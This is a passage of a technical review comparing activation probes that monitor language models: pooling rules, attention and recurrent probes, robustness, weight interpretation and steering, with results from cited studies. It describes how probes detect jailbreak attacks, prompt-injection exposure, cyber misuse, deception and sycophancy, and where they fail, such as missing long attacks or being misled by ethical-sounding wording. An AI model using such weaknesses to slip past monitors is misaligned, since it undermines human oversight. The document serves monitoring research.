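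EleutherAI also trained the probes differently. The last-token and mean probes had 2,000 steps with LBFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss and works well on smooth convex problems, while the attention probes had 500 steps with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent. When EleutherAI trained the mean probes with AdamW instead, they did worse, and the eight-head attention probes beat them every time rather than most of the time. Using AdamW throughout would therefore have overstated the benefit of attention. The comparison with LBFGS may understate it, since the attention probes had fewer steps and a different optimiser.

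Which fixed rule works better can also change from layer to layer. Zeng and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered a question about an image correctly, using the same small classifier on different pooled vectors. The table shows the AUROC on one of their datasets, A-OKVQA, from a single training run.

| Layer | Last token | Mean over text tokens | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
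| 4 | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.569 |
| 12 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| 16 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.710 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| 24 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.729 |

Averaging over the text worked slightly better in the early layers, while using the last token worked better from layer 16 on, probably because the model gathers evidence at the end of the prompt before answering. Comparing the two rules only at layer 8 would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them only at layer 24.

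Zeng and colleagues then compared an attention probe with the last-token probe on five datasets and three models. Attention had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 15 combinations. The average gain was 0.025, the largest was 0.052, and the three losses were all below 0.014. The last token was the best fixed rule they had found, so it was a harder test for attention than a poorly chosen rule would have been.

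McKenzie and colleagues found little difference between mean and learned pooling, though their last-token probe did poorly on high-stakes conversations. They trained their probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. The attention probe did best on the development datasets, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but the softmax probe did slightly better on the final test sets. Mean pooling was close behind both.

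Despite these averages, the probes miss many high-stakes conversations at a strict threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to trigger a false alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

The mean-pooled probe did best of the three when there was little training data, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more examples. An attention probe has about twice as many weights as a mean-pooled linear probe, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the softmax probe has no more weights than the mean-pooled one. With few examples, errors in the softmax probe's one learned vector affect both the token scores and their weights, while plain averaging can smooth some of these errors out.

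Adding labelled conversations from the datasets on which the probes would be tested made a larger difference. As few as 32 improved the probes' performance. With enough of these conversations, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself when McKenzie and colleagues asked it to judge the stakes.

### How long the texts are

Probe designs differ most in performance when the test texts are much longer than the training texts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, and the attacks among these had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they buried requests in computer code, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

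The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each probe flagged and the share of attacks it missed. "Rolling attention" takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. "Maximum per head" is the MultiMax rule, which adds up the highest token score from each head. The overall error is a weighted average over these and several other test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

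| Probe | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
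| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Maximum per head | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Trained with attention, read with maximum per head | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 21.93% |

On short prompts, the attention probe missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the mean-pooled linear probe. The gap was wider in conversations that became malicious over several turns, where the linear probe missed 63.3% of attacks and the attention probe missed 35.9%. These gains can't all be credited to attention, because the attention probe first passes each token vector through an MLP.

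This advantage helped little on long prompts until the training set included long examples. The attention probe then had the lowest overall error of any probe tested. Rolling attention came close, with an error of 2.64%, without training on long examples, which matters because such training takes so much compute. Kramár and colleagues also tested probes on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, and ordinary attention probes did very well. Rolling attention's windows are mainly useful when a probe has to handle longer texts than it saw in training.

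The rules that take a maximum caught nearly every long attack, but most of them also raised more false alarms. Using more heads made this much worse. A 20-head probe trained and read with the maximum per head flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 7.76% for the version in the table. Each head adds its own highest score, so every extra head is another chance for an irrelevant token to raise the total. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training with rolling attention and taking the maximum per head only at test time. That probe flagged 1.85% of long harmless prompts and missed 1.73% of long attacks, for an overall error of 2.50%.

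The overall ranking depends on how much weight missed attacks get relative to false alarms. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, while the maximum-per-head probe missed 0.4%. The plain attention probe still had a lower overall error because it never flagged a long harmless prompt. That weighting makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless and a false alarm interrupts a customer. A team that can send flagged prompts to a second, slower check might reasonably prefer the maximum-per-head probe.

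Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 training runs. This could favour attention and MLP probes, whose results vary more with the starting point than a linear probe's, but the effect was small. For the typical design, choosing the best validation run instead of the median one lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points. When median runs were compared, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the mean-pooled linear probe had 6.4%, a difference of 3.9 points.

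The training runs were also repeatedly resampled to compare designs. Rolling attention beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of the resamples and beat the linear probes in all of them. It won about half the time against the other leading designs, which included a probe found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically. That probe had an overall error of 2.53%. So there is good evidence that handling length well is better than ignoring it, but no evidence that any one way of handling it is best.

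### When the topic or task changes

Test data can differ from training data in more than length. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a language model's answers were, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on how much the average quality of the answers improves after discarding those the probe rates least reliable. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0, and a worse-than-random one below 0.

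The table averages results over two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and three question-answering datasets. All the probes used vectors from a middle layer and were trained on 1,800 examples. For the middle column, the examples came from nine other datasets, some for question answering and some for summarisation. For the last column, they came only from summarisation data.

| Probe | Same dataset | Other datasets | Different task |
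|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, four layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| MLP, two layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MLP, five layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Small transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution on compressed vectors | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On familiar data, the four-layer MLP was 0.06 better than the linear probe trained by gradient descent, but that lead disappeared when the task changed. The number of layers in the MLP made little difference anywhere. The small differences in the last column could be chance, since the four-layer MLP's scores on a different task had a standard deviation of 0.05 when Stacey and colleagues repeated its training on Llama five times.

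Stacey and colleagues conclude that complex probes are not much more robust, and that linear ones can be much less robust. Their linear results differ mainly by training method. The exact solution is the set of weights that minimises the squared error on the training examples. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so with 1,800 examples a linear probe can usually match every training score exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent approaches such a fit gradually, and stopping early probably keeps much of the noise out. Compressing the vectors to fewer coordinates before solving also limits how much noise the probe can fit, and raised the score on a different task from 0.05 to 0.16.

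Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the linear probe to be the most robust on a different problem. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, they trained probes to recognise when a tool has just returned text containing an attacker's hidden instructions to an AI agent. They compared the designs using four layers of Qwen3-8B and tested them only on kinds of attack, tasks and agent instructions that were absent from training.

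The linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.964, with scores ranging from 0.948 to 0.972 across the four layers. The MLPs ranged from 0.892 to 0.947, so the best MLP scored slightly below the worst linear probe. MLPs with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, averaged 0.897. Giving the linear probe three neighbouring layers at once lowered its average to 0.956. In this test, neither a more flexible classifier nor a larger input helped the probe generalise.

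These results conflict less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues trained their linear probes by gradient descent. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, linear probes trained that way did as well as the MLPs when the task changed, and the poor linear results came from probes fitted with the exact solution.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. A linear probe can detect planted instructions so easily that an MLP has little room to improve on it, and the MLP's extra flexibility may mostly fit peculiarities of the training attacks. Whether an answer is correct is harder to read from the vectors, so an MLP has more room to improve on a linear probe when the data resemble its training data. Dong and colleagues didn't use pooling in their comparison either, since every probe read one fixed token near the start of the agent's turn. Their results therefore can't be used to determine whether an MLP helps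 after averaging.

Training settings could explain part of the MLP's disadvantage. Dong and colleagues trained all three designs with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. In a separate test at that batch size, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 lowered the linear probe's average AUROC from 0.969 to 0.919, a drop about as large as the gap between the linear probes and the MLPs. An MLP might have done better with settings chosen for it, but the result is still useful to anyone who wants a probe that works without much tuning.

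Stacey and colleagues found that the choice of tokens and layer mattered more than the classifier, though an ordinary test set would have made these choices look nearly equivalent. On familiar data, their four-layer MLP scored 0.58 with the average over the response and 0.57 with its last token. On a different task, the average scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09. A token picked at random from the response scored 0.20 on that task, and the average over the prompt and response together scored 0.06. A middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 on a different task, while the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05.

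For short-answer questions, a much simpler method beat every probe trained on a different task. The probability Llama gave to its own answer, which requires no labelled data, scored 0.57, while the best of those probes scored 0.35. For longer answers, Llama's probability was no better than chance, but most probes were also close to chance when tested on data unlike their training data.

Learned pooling can also lose most of its benefit on new datasets. When Zeng and colleagues trained on four of their datasets and tested on the fifth, the attention probe's average lead over the last-token probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.019 to 0.006. Attention did help with milder changes to the images. Adding noise, blur or compression lowered the last-token probe's AUROC by an average of 0.053 and the attention probe's by 0.027. This may be because a weighted average over many tokens changes less when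 some of them are distorted.

### Finding harm within a conversation

A monitor may also need to identify which part of a conversation is harmful, so that it can stop a dangerous answer without blocking a refusal. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe to do this on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. The test conversations had a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

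Their probe first reduces each token vector from 5,120 numbers to 64 with a small nonlinear layer. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token:

memory_t = (1 − z_t) × memory_{t−1} + z_t × c_t

A minGRU probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers, each with its own gate z_t between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 replaces the old memory with new content c_t, while a gate near 0 keeps the old memory. Both z_t and c_t depend on the current token. The design resembles the exponential moving average, but the probe learns how quickly to forget. A linear step turns the memory into a score.

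Alfano and colleagues compared this recurrent probe with an MLP that scores each token on its own and a single-head attention probe that averages over everything up to the current token. They measured AUROC over false positive rates of up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. For isolated requests, they used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless prompts from an outside source.

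| Probe | Harmful chunks | Harmful conversations | Isolated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| MLP on each token | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| Attention, one query | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.873 |

The recurrent probe beat the attention probe by 0.098 on chunks but by only 0.020 on whole conversations. On isolated requests, the attention probe was slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error. The recurrent probe is therefore better mainly at locating harm. Its memory doesn't seem essential for recognising a harmful request, because the MLP probe has no memory and did just as well on isolated requests.

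The attention probe's weakness on chunks probably comes from averaging over the whole conversation so far. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the request keeps its weight in the average, and the score may stay high during the refusal. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in about 5% of harmless validation conversations, the attention probe caught 88.4% of harmful chunks and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones. The recurrent probe caught 93.1% and flagged 10.8%.

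Another attention probe supports this explanation. It computed a new query for each token, as a language model's own attention does, and scored 0.871 on chunks, close to the recurrent probe. Changing the query as the conversation moves on seems to recover most of the loss, though full self-attention takes much more compute.

Probe size does not explain the ranking. The MLP has nearly twice as many parameters as the recurrent probe, yet it did worse on chunks. It is larger because it compresses each token vector to 128 numbers instead of 64. The compression step accounts for about 94% of the recurrent probe's 349,697 parameters, and the single-query attention probe uses a compression step of the same size as the recurrent probe's.

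As in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the more complex probe outperformed the simpler one only with enough training data. The recurrent probe and the MLP performed about equally well with 10,000 training chunks, but the recurrent probe gained more from further data and was still improving at a million chunks.

The kind of training data mattered even more. Alfano and colleagues trained all three designs on synthetic conversations alone, then on a mixture of about the same size that included conversations from real use and from outside suppliers. The table shows the probes' scores for detecting harmful chunks in new conversations from these added sources.

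| Probe | Synthetic training data only | Mixed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| MLP on each token | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Attention, one query | 0.625 | 0.713 |

The weakest design trained on mixed data did better than the strongest design trained on synthetic data alone. The ranking of the designs stayed the same, so the recurrent probe's advantage seems to carry over to new sources, though having the right training data matters more.

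The labels had an even larger effect. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent design with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk, its score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for recognising harmful conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A probe that recognises harmful conversations very well may therefore be poor at locating the harm within them. A language model supplied the labels for both training and testing, so all these scores measure agreement with that model's labels.

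### What a better score shows

In nearly all these comparisons, the probe changed but the vectors stayed the same. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to their attention probe's training data, it began to catch nearly every long attack, though Gemini represented attacks no better than before. The earlier failure therefore came from the probe, since the vectors must already have held the information that the retrained probe used.

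The type of probe that succeeds can be a poor guide to how the model holds the information. On three datasets, Zeng and colleagues' attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.807 for their last-token probe. A much wider MLP on the last token alone, with 30 million parameters instead of one million, reached 0.829. The attention probe's gain therefore doesn't establish that evidence about the answer's correctness was spread over the tokens and partly missing from the last one. The scores fit two other explanations. The last token may have held the extra evidence in a form that the smaller classifier could not detect, or the attention probe and the wider MLP may have used different evidence that was about equally useful.

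Training a copy of one of the model's layers for the task raised the average further, to 0.863, but this improvement is not evidence about the original model's vectors.

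## What can be read from a probe's weights

Two probes with the same score may use different evidence, so researchers often inspect a trained probe to find out what it relies on. The probe's design determines what they can inspect.

A linear probe has one weight vector, which defines the same direction for every text. An attention probe has a query vector and a value vector for each head, so a probe with eight heads has 16 vectors. It also produces attention weights for each text, which a researcher can display over the tokens. If an MLP transforms the token vectors first, as in Kramár and colleagues' probe, the query and value vectors apply to the MLP's output and don't define directions in the model's activation space.

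An MLP probe has no single direction, because the change that raises its score fastest depends on the starting vector. In the earlier negation example, the probe is ReLU(a − n) + ReLU(n − a) − 1. The vector for "good" is (1, −1), and the score rises fastest from there in the direction (1, −1). The vector for "not bad" is (−1, 1), where the fastest increase is in the opposite direction. These two directions average to zero, although the probe classifies both phrases correctly.

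### Why large weights can mislead

It is tempting to read a linear probe's weights as a map of where the model stores a property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that this can fail. They were writing about classifiers trained on brain recordings, but the same arithmetic applies to token vectors. Suppose that one coordinate holds sentiment s plus an unrelated disturbance d, such as how formal the text is, and that another coordinate holds only the disturbance:

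h₁ = s + d and h₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly. Both weights are the same size, but h₂ contains no information about sentiment, and the probe uses it only to subtract the disturbance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such a coordinate a suppressor. Rating each coordinate by its gradient doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient of a linear model is w, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out.

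A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the average vectors of two equally common classes are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, which means that they tend to move in opposite directions. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of this covariance matrix:

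w ∝ [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]⁻¹ (3, 0) ∝ (1, 2)

With w = (1, 2), the classes' average scores are still 3 apart, but the variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 0.42 because the noise in the two coordinates partly cancels. The score's correlation with the label is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, since it extracts the property, and distinguish it from the pattern a, which describes how the vectors change along with the extracted score. For a single direction, the relation between them is

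a = Σ_h w / Var(w · h)

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the vectors over all texts. Each entry of a tells us how much that coordinate changes, on average, when the score rises by 1. In the example, the gap between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first coordinate, so

Σ_h w = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] (1, 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is a = (1, 0), which correctly shows that the whole difference is in the first coordinate. The filter and the pattern point the same way only in special cases, such as when the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every coordinate.

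*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also finds that the pattern gives the suppressor no importance in a similar two-coordinate problem. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the classifier does when one coordinate is shuffled across the examples, can give it some. Both results are defensible, because the classifier uses the suppressor even though the suppressor alone does not predict the label.

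The distinction matters whenever researchers compare directions. If the weights of a deception probe point away from a direction for fiction, the model may represent deception and fiction as opposites, or the probe may be subtracting fiction because it interferes with the signal for deception. The pattern can also mislead, because it includes anything that correlates with the property in the data. If the favourable reviews are also longer, the pattern will include length.

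Small datasets make w still harder to interpret. With 2,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, at least 2,096 independent directions are at right angles to every training vector, and adding any of them to w leaves every training score unchanged. Two probes can therefore give every training text the same score and have very different weights. Their patterns are identical if we calculate them from the training texts, because the pattern depends only on the vectors and the scores.

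### Directions as sums of a few internal vectors

A single coordinate of a token vector usually means little to a person, so even a correct pattern is hard to interpret. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a method that rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's internal vectors, while maintaining the probe's performance on its task. With ten vectors,

w ≈ c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c₁₀h₁₀

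and the score of a new vector h, before the constant, is

w · h ≈ c₁(h₁ · h) + c₂(h₂ · h) + … + c₁₀(h₁₀ · h)

The score is then a weighted sum of the new vector's similarities to ten known ones, and a researcher can read the texts that produced them. A linear probe trained by gradient descent from zero weights always has a direction that is a weighted sum of its training vectors, because each step adds multiples of them, but it is interesting that as few as ten can be enough. Some of the ten may serve to cancel noise, so a text with a large coefficient need not be a clear example of the property.

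Leask and Al Moubayed also used the method to study fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a purpose. A probe trained on the original model often does poorly on the fine-tuned one, possibly because the model now represents the property differently. Their rewritten probes are unaffected by affine transformations, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the whole space. They found that such transformations explained part of the poor performance in some cases, so the structure of the space had changed less than other methods indicated.

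### Attention logits and value scores

McKenzie and colleagues showed each token's attention logit and value score for their probe, which detects high-stakes conversations. In one request, "money" and "launder" scored high on both, and the probe classified the request as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high value score, but the highest attention logits went to "research" and "purposes", which had lower value scores. The probe classified this request as low-stakes.

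Some invented numbers show how this happens.

| Token | Attention logit | Attention weight | Value score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jammer | 0 | 0.02 | +4 | +0.10 |
| research | 3 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.49 |
| purposes | 3 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.49 |

The contributions add up to −0.88, so with a threshold of zero the probe classifies the request as low-stakes. The plain mean of the value scores is +0.67, which would make it high-stakes, so a researcher who saw only those scores would predict the wrong output. The attention weights alone would not show that "jammer" had scored as high-stakes. A display for human reviewers should therefore include both the value scores and the attention weights, or at least their product.

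This separation may also make the probe easier to mislead, since reassuring words can take weight away from alarming ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe could fail on requests with ethical-sounding language, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering".

### Where attention goes, and how it spreads over heads

Attention weights can show what a probe has learned from its dataset. EleutherAI reports that on a collection of short biographies, its single-head probe put its weight on words related to gender. Those words are the right evidence for predicting a person's gender, but if the probe were predicting occupation, weight on them would suggest that it relies on a stereotype.

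*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests an attention probe on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophantic and candid replies in its data share a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and differ mainly in the final answer. The probe's weights matched this design. In one sycophantic reply, the probe put 0.38 of its weight on the token that echoed the user's answer.

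Attention weights become harder to read as a probe gets more heads. EleutherAI measured how widely each head spreads its attention by dividing the entropy of its weights, −Σ α_t ln α_t, by ln n, the entropy of equal weights over n tokens. A ratio of 1 means equal weights, and a ratio near 0 means that almost all the weight is on one token. If one token in a text of 100 has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is 0.65. Averaged over texts and heads, the ratio generally rose from one head to two and again from two to eight, but it varied a great deal between datasets.

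We can't tell from the average whether every head spreads its attention a little more or whether a few heads are sharp and the rest nearly uniform. The second is plausible, because EleutherAI started every head with equal weights on all tokens, and training would probably change a head little if the task doesn't need it. A researcher can check by plotting the heads separately. Heads can also cancel each other's contributions, so a token with a large total attention weight may have little effect on the score.

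### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. The classifiers they studied had almost the same pooling step as an attention probe, but in most of them the researchers trained the attention together with an encoder beneath it.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. They compared each word's attention weight with the gradient for that word, and with the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With their main encoder, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, the average τ between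 attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about baseball or hockey. When they replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, most of the attention weight was on "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Such alternatives existed for many texts in all the datasets. The main exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

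Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the importance of the encoded vectors that go into the attention step, leaving aside what the encoder did to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In networks that pool over sentences, 8–12% of texts had a decision that changed when only the highest weight was zeroed but not when a random sentence's weight was. In 84–90% of texts, neither change affected the decision.

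Serrano and Smith also removed vectors in order, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of 16 networks with encoders, ranking the vectors by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention for more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They object that Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argue that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. In their own tests, they first fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. Learned attention made so little difference there that those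 datasets could not be used to settle whether it explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a single network per dataset to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This worked, but the attention could not be made as different as when Jain and Wallace searched separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the new attention weights were as informative as the old ones by using each set in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

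| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simpler network learned, so they contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. A later paper, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), found that the same training method did not produce different attention on question answering and inference between sentences.

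The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different attention can support the same predictions in some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one true account of a decision. But they argue that attention can still give a plausible account, which may be all some users need.

### What changes when the encoder is frozen

In the recurrent networks, training could change the vectors as well as the attention. The encoder could copy the evidence for a class to every position, so that almost any attention weights would give the same result. Training a probe cannot do this, because the model's vectors are fixed. If a probe's attention weights make little difference, either the text repeats its evidence or the model has spread it over many tokens.

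It is also not very surprising that alternative weights exist, because any weights that produce the same average of the value scores give the same score. For a film review of average length, 179 tokens, the weights can vary in 178 independent ways, and keeping the score the same removes only one of them. But a probe uses the same query vector for every text, so its weights can't be set separately for each text.

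For a probe with one head, a researcher can calculate Serrano and Smith's removal test without running the model again. If S is the weighted average of the value scores and s_t is the value score of token t, removing that token from the pooling changes the score by

α_t (S − s_t) / (1 − α_t)

A token can therefore have a large weight and still make little difference, if its value score is close to the average. In the invented "jammer" example, "research" has 49% of the weight, but removing it only raises the score from −0.88 to −0.76, because most of its weight shifts to "purposes". Removing both raises the score to +4. This may be why so many single removals left the decisions of Serrano and Smith's classifiers unchanged.

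Even when the model is frozen, a probe's weight on a token is not a weight on that word alone, because the token's vector can also represent other words. The vector for "purposes" may represent the phrase "for research purposes" or the tone of the whole request up to that point. In an extreme case, a language model stored sentiment at commas, so a probe that put all its weight on commas could be detecting the opinion expressed by the words before them. Jain and Wallace suspect that the poor agreement they found arose because the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words. Agreement was much better when words were processed separately, which supports their explanation.

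To test the word itself, a researcher has to change the text and run the model again. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a harmless question from someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. Their probe classified the question as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they deleted "emergency". This is direct evidence that the word affected the classification, although it could have done so through the vectors of later tokens as well as its own.

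### Adding probe directions to the model

Researchers can use steering to test whether a probe's direction affects the model's output. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's vectors while it runs. Haufe and colleagues' distinction suggests the pattern should steer better than the filter. In their two-coordinate example, a step along the filter (1, 2) mostly changes the second coordinate, where the classes do not differ.

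Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in the three models they had used to compare reading positions. They constructed a range of directions between the best linear discriminant and the plain difference between the class averages, Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for correlated noise, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. If Σ_W is invertible, the pattern of the uncorrected discriminant (λ = 0) is exactly proportional to Δμ, so increasing λ from 0 moves the direction from a filter toward that filter's own pattern. For a fair comparison, the directions' steering effects were compared at the same level of side effect, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

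Detection was best with λ near the average variance within the classes, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. In all six combinations of model and property, steering worked best much closer to Δμ, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as Δμ did.

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect. But Sadeghi and Becker used different texts for detecting and steering. When they used matching texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the best detector and the best steering direction still differed. They calculated all these directions from averages and covariances, so the results do not directly cover probes trained by gradient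 descent.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares three directions for steering Llama-3.1-8B: the difference between class averages, the weights of a mean-pooled linear probe, and the value vector of an attention probe. The researchers scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the gap between the classes. They steered the model on a transcript without the behaviour, then asked it whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect on the answer, and a score of 1 means that it changed the answer as much as replacing the transcript with one that showed the behaviour.

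On new conversations about high-stakes situations, steering at a strength of 2 scored 1.34 with the difference between averages, 0.68 with the attention probe and 0.32 with the linear probe. On new role-playing dialogues with deception, the scores were 0.35, 0.21 and 0.04. The linear probe had been the best detector on both datasets, so the best direction for detection was again not the best for steering.

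Part of this order reversed for sycophancy. On new arithmetic questions, the attention probe's direction scored 0.77 at a strength of 2, and its effect grew steadily with strength. The linear probe's score stayed within 0.07 of zero, and the effect of the difference between averages was erratic. The researchers suggest that averaging over the reply diluted the signal from the one token that mattered, while the attention probe had learned its value vector mostly from that token. They did not steer with a direction fitted at the last token, which had detected sycophancy best and might also have steered well.

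These scores measure how the model judges a transcript, not how it behaves. Another language model rated the replies Llama wrote under steering, and on new data the ratings hardly changed in most cases. On the high-stakes conversations, the largest rise was from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. In the sycophancy test, steering with the difference between averages at a strength of 1 made Llama less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, with a score of −0.92, but the rated sycophancy of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Those replies were also much less coherent, with a rating of 4.17 compared with 9.21 at half that strength.
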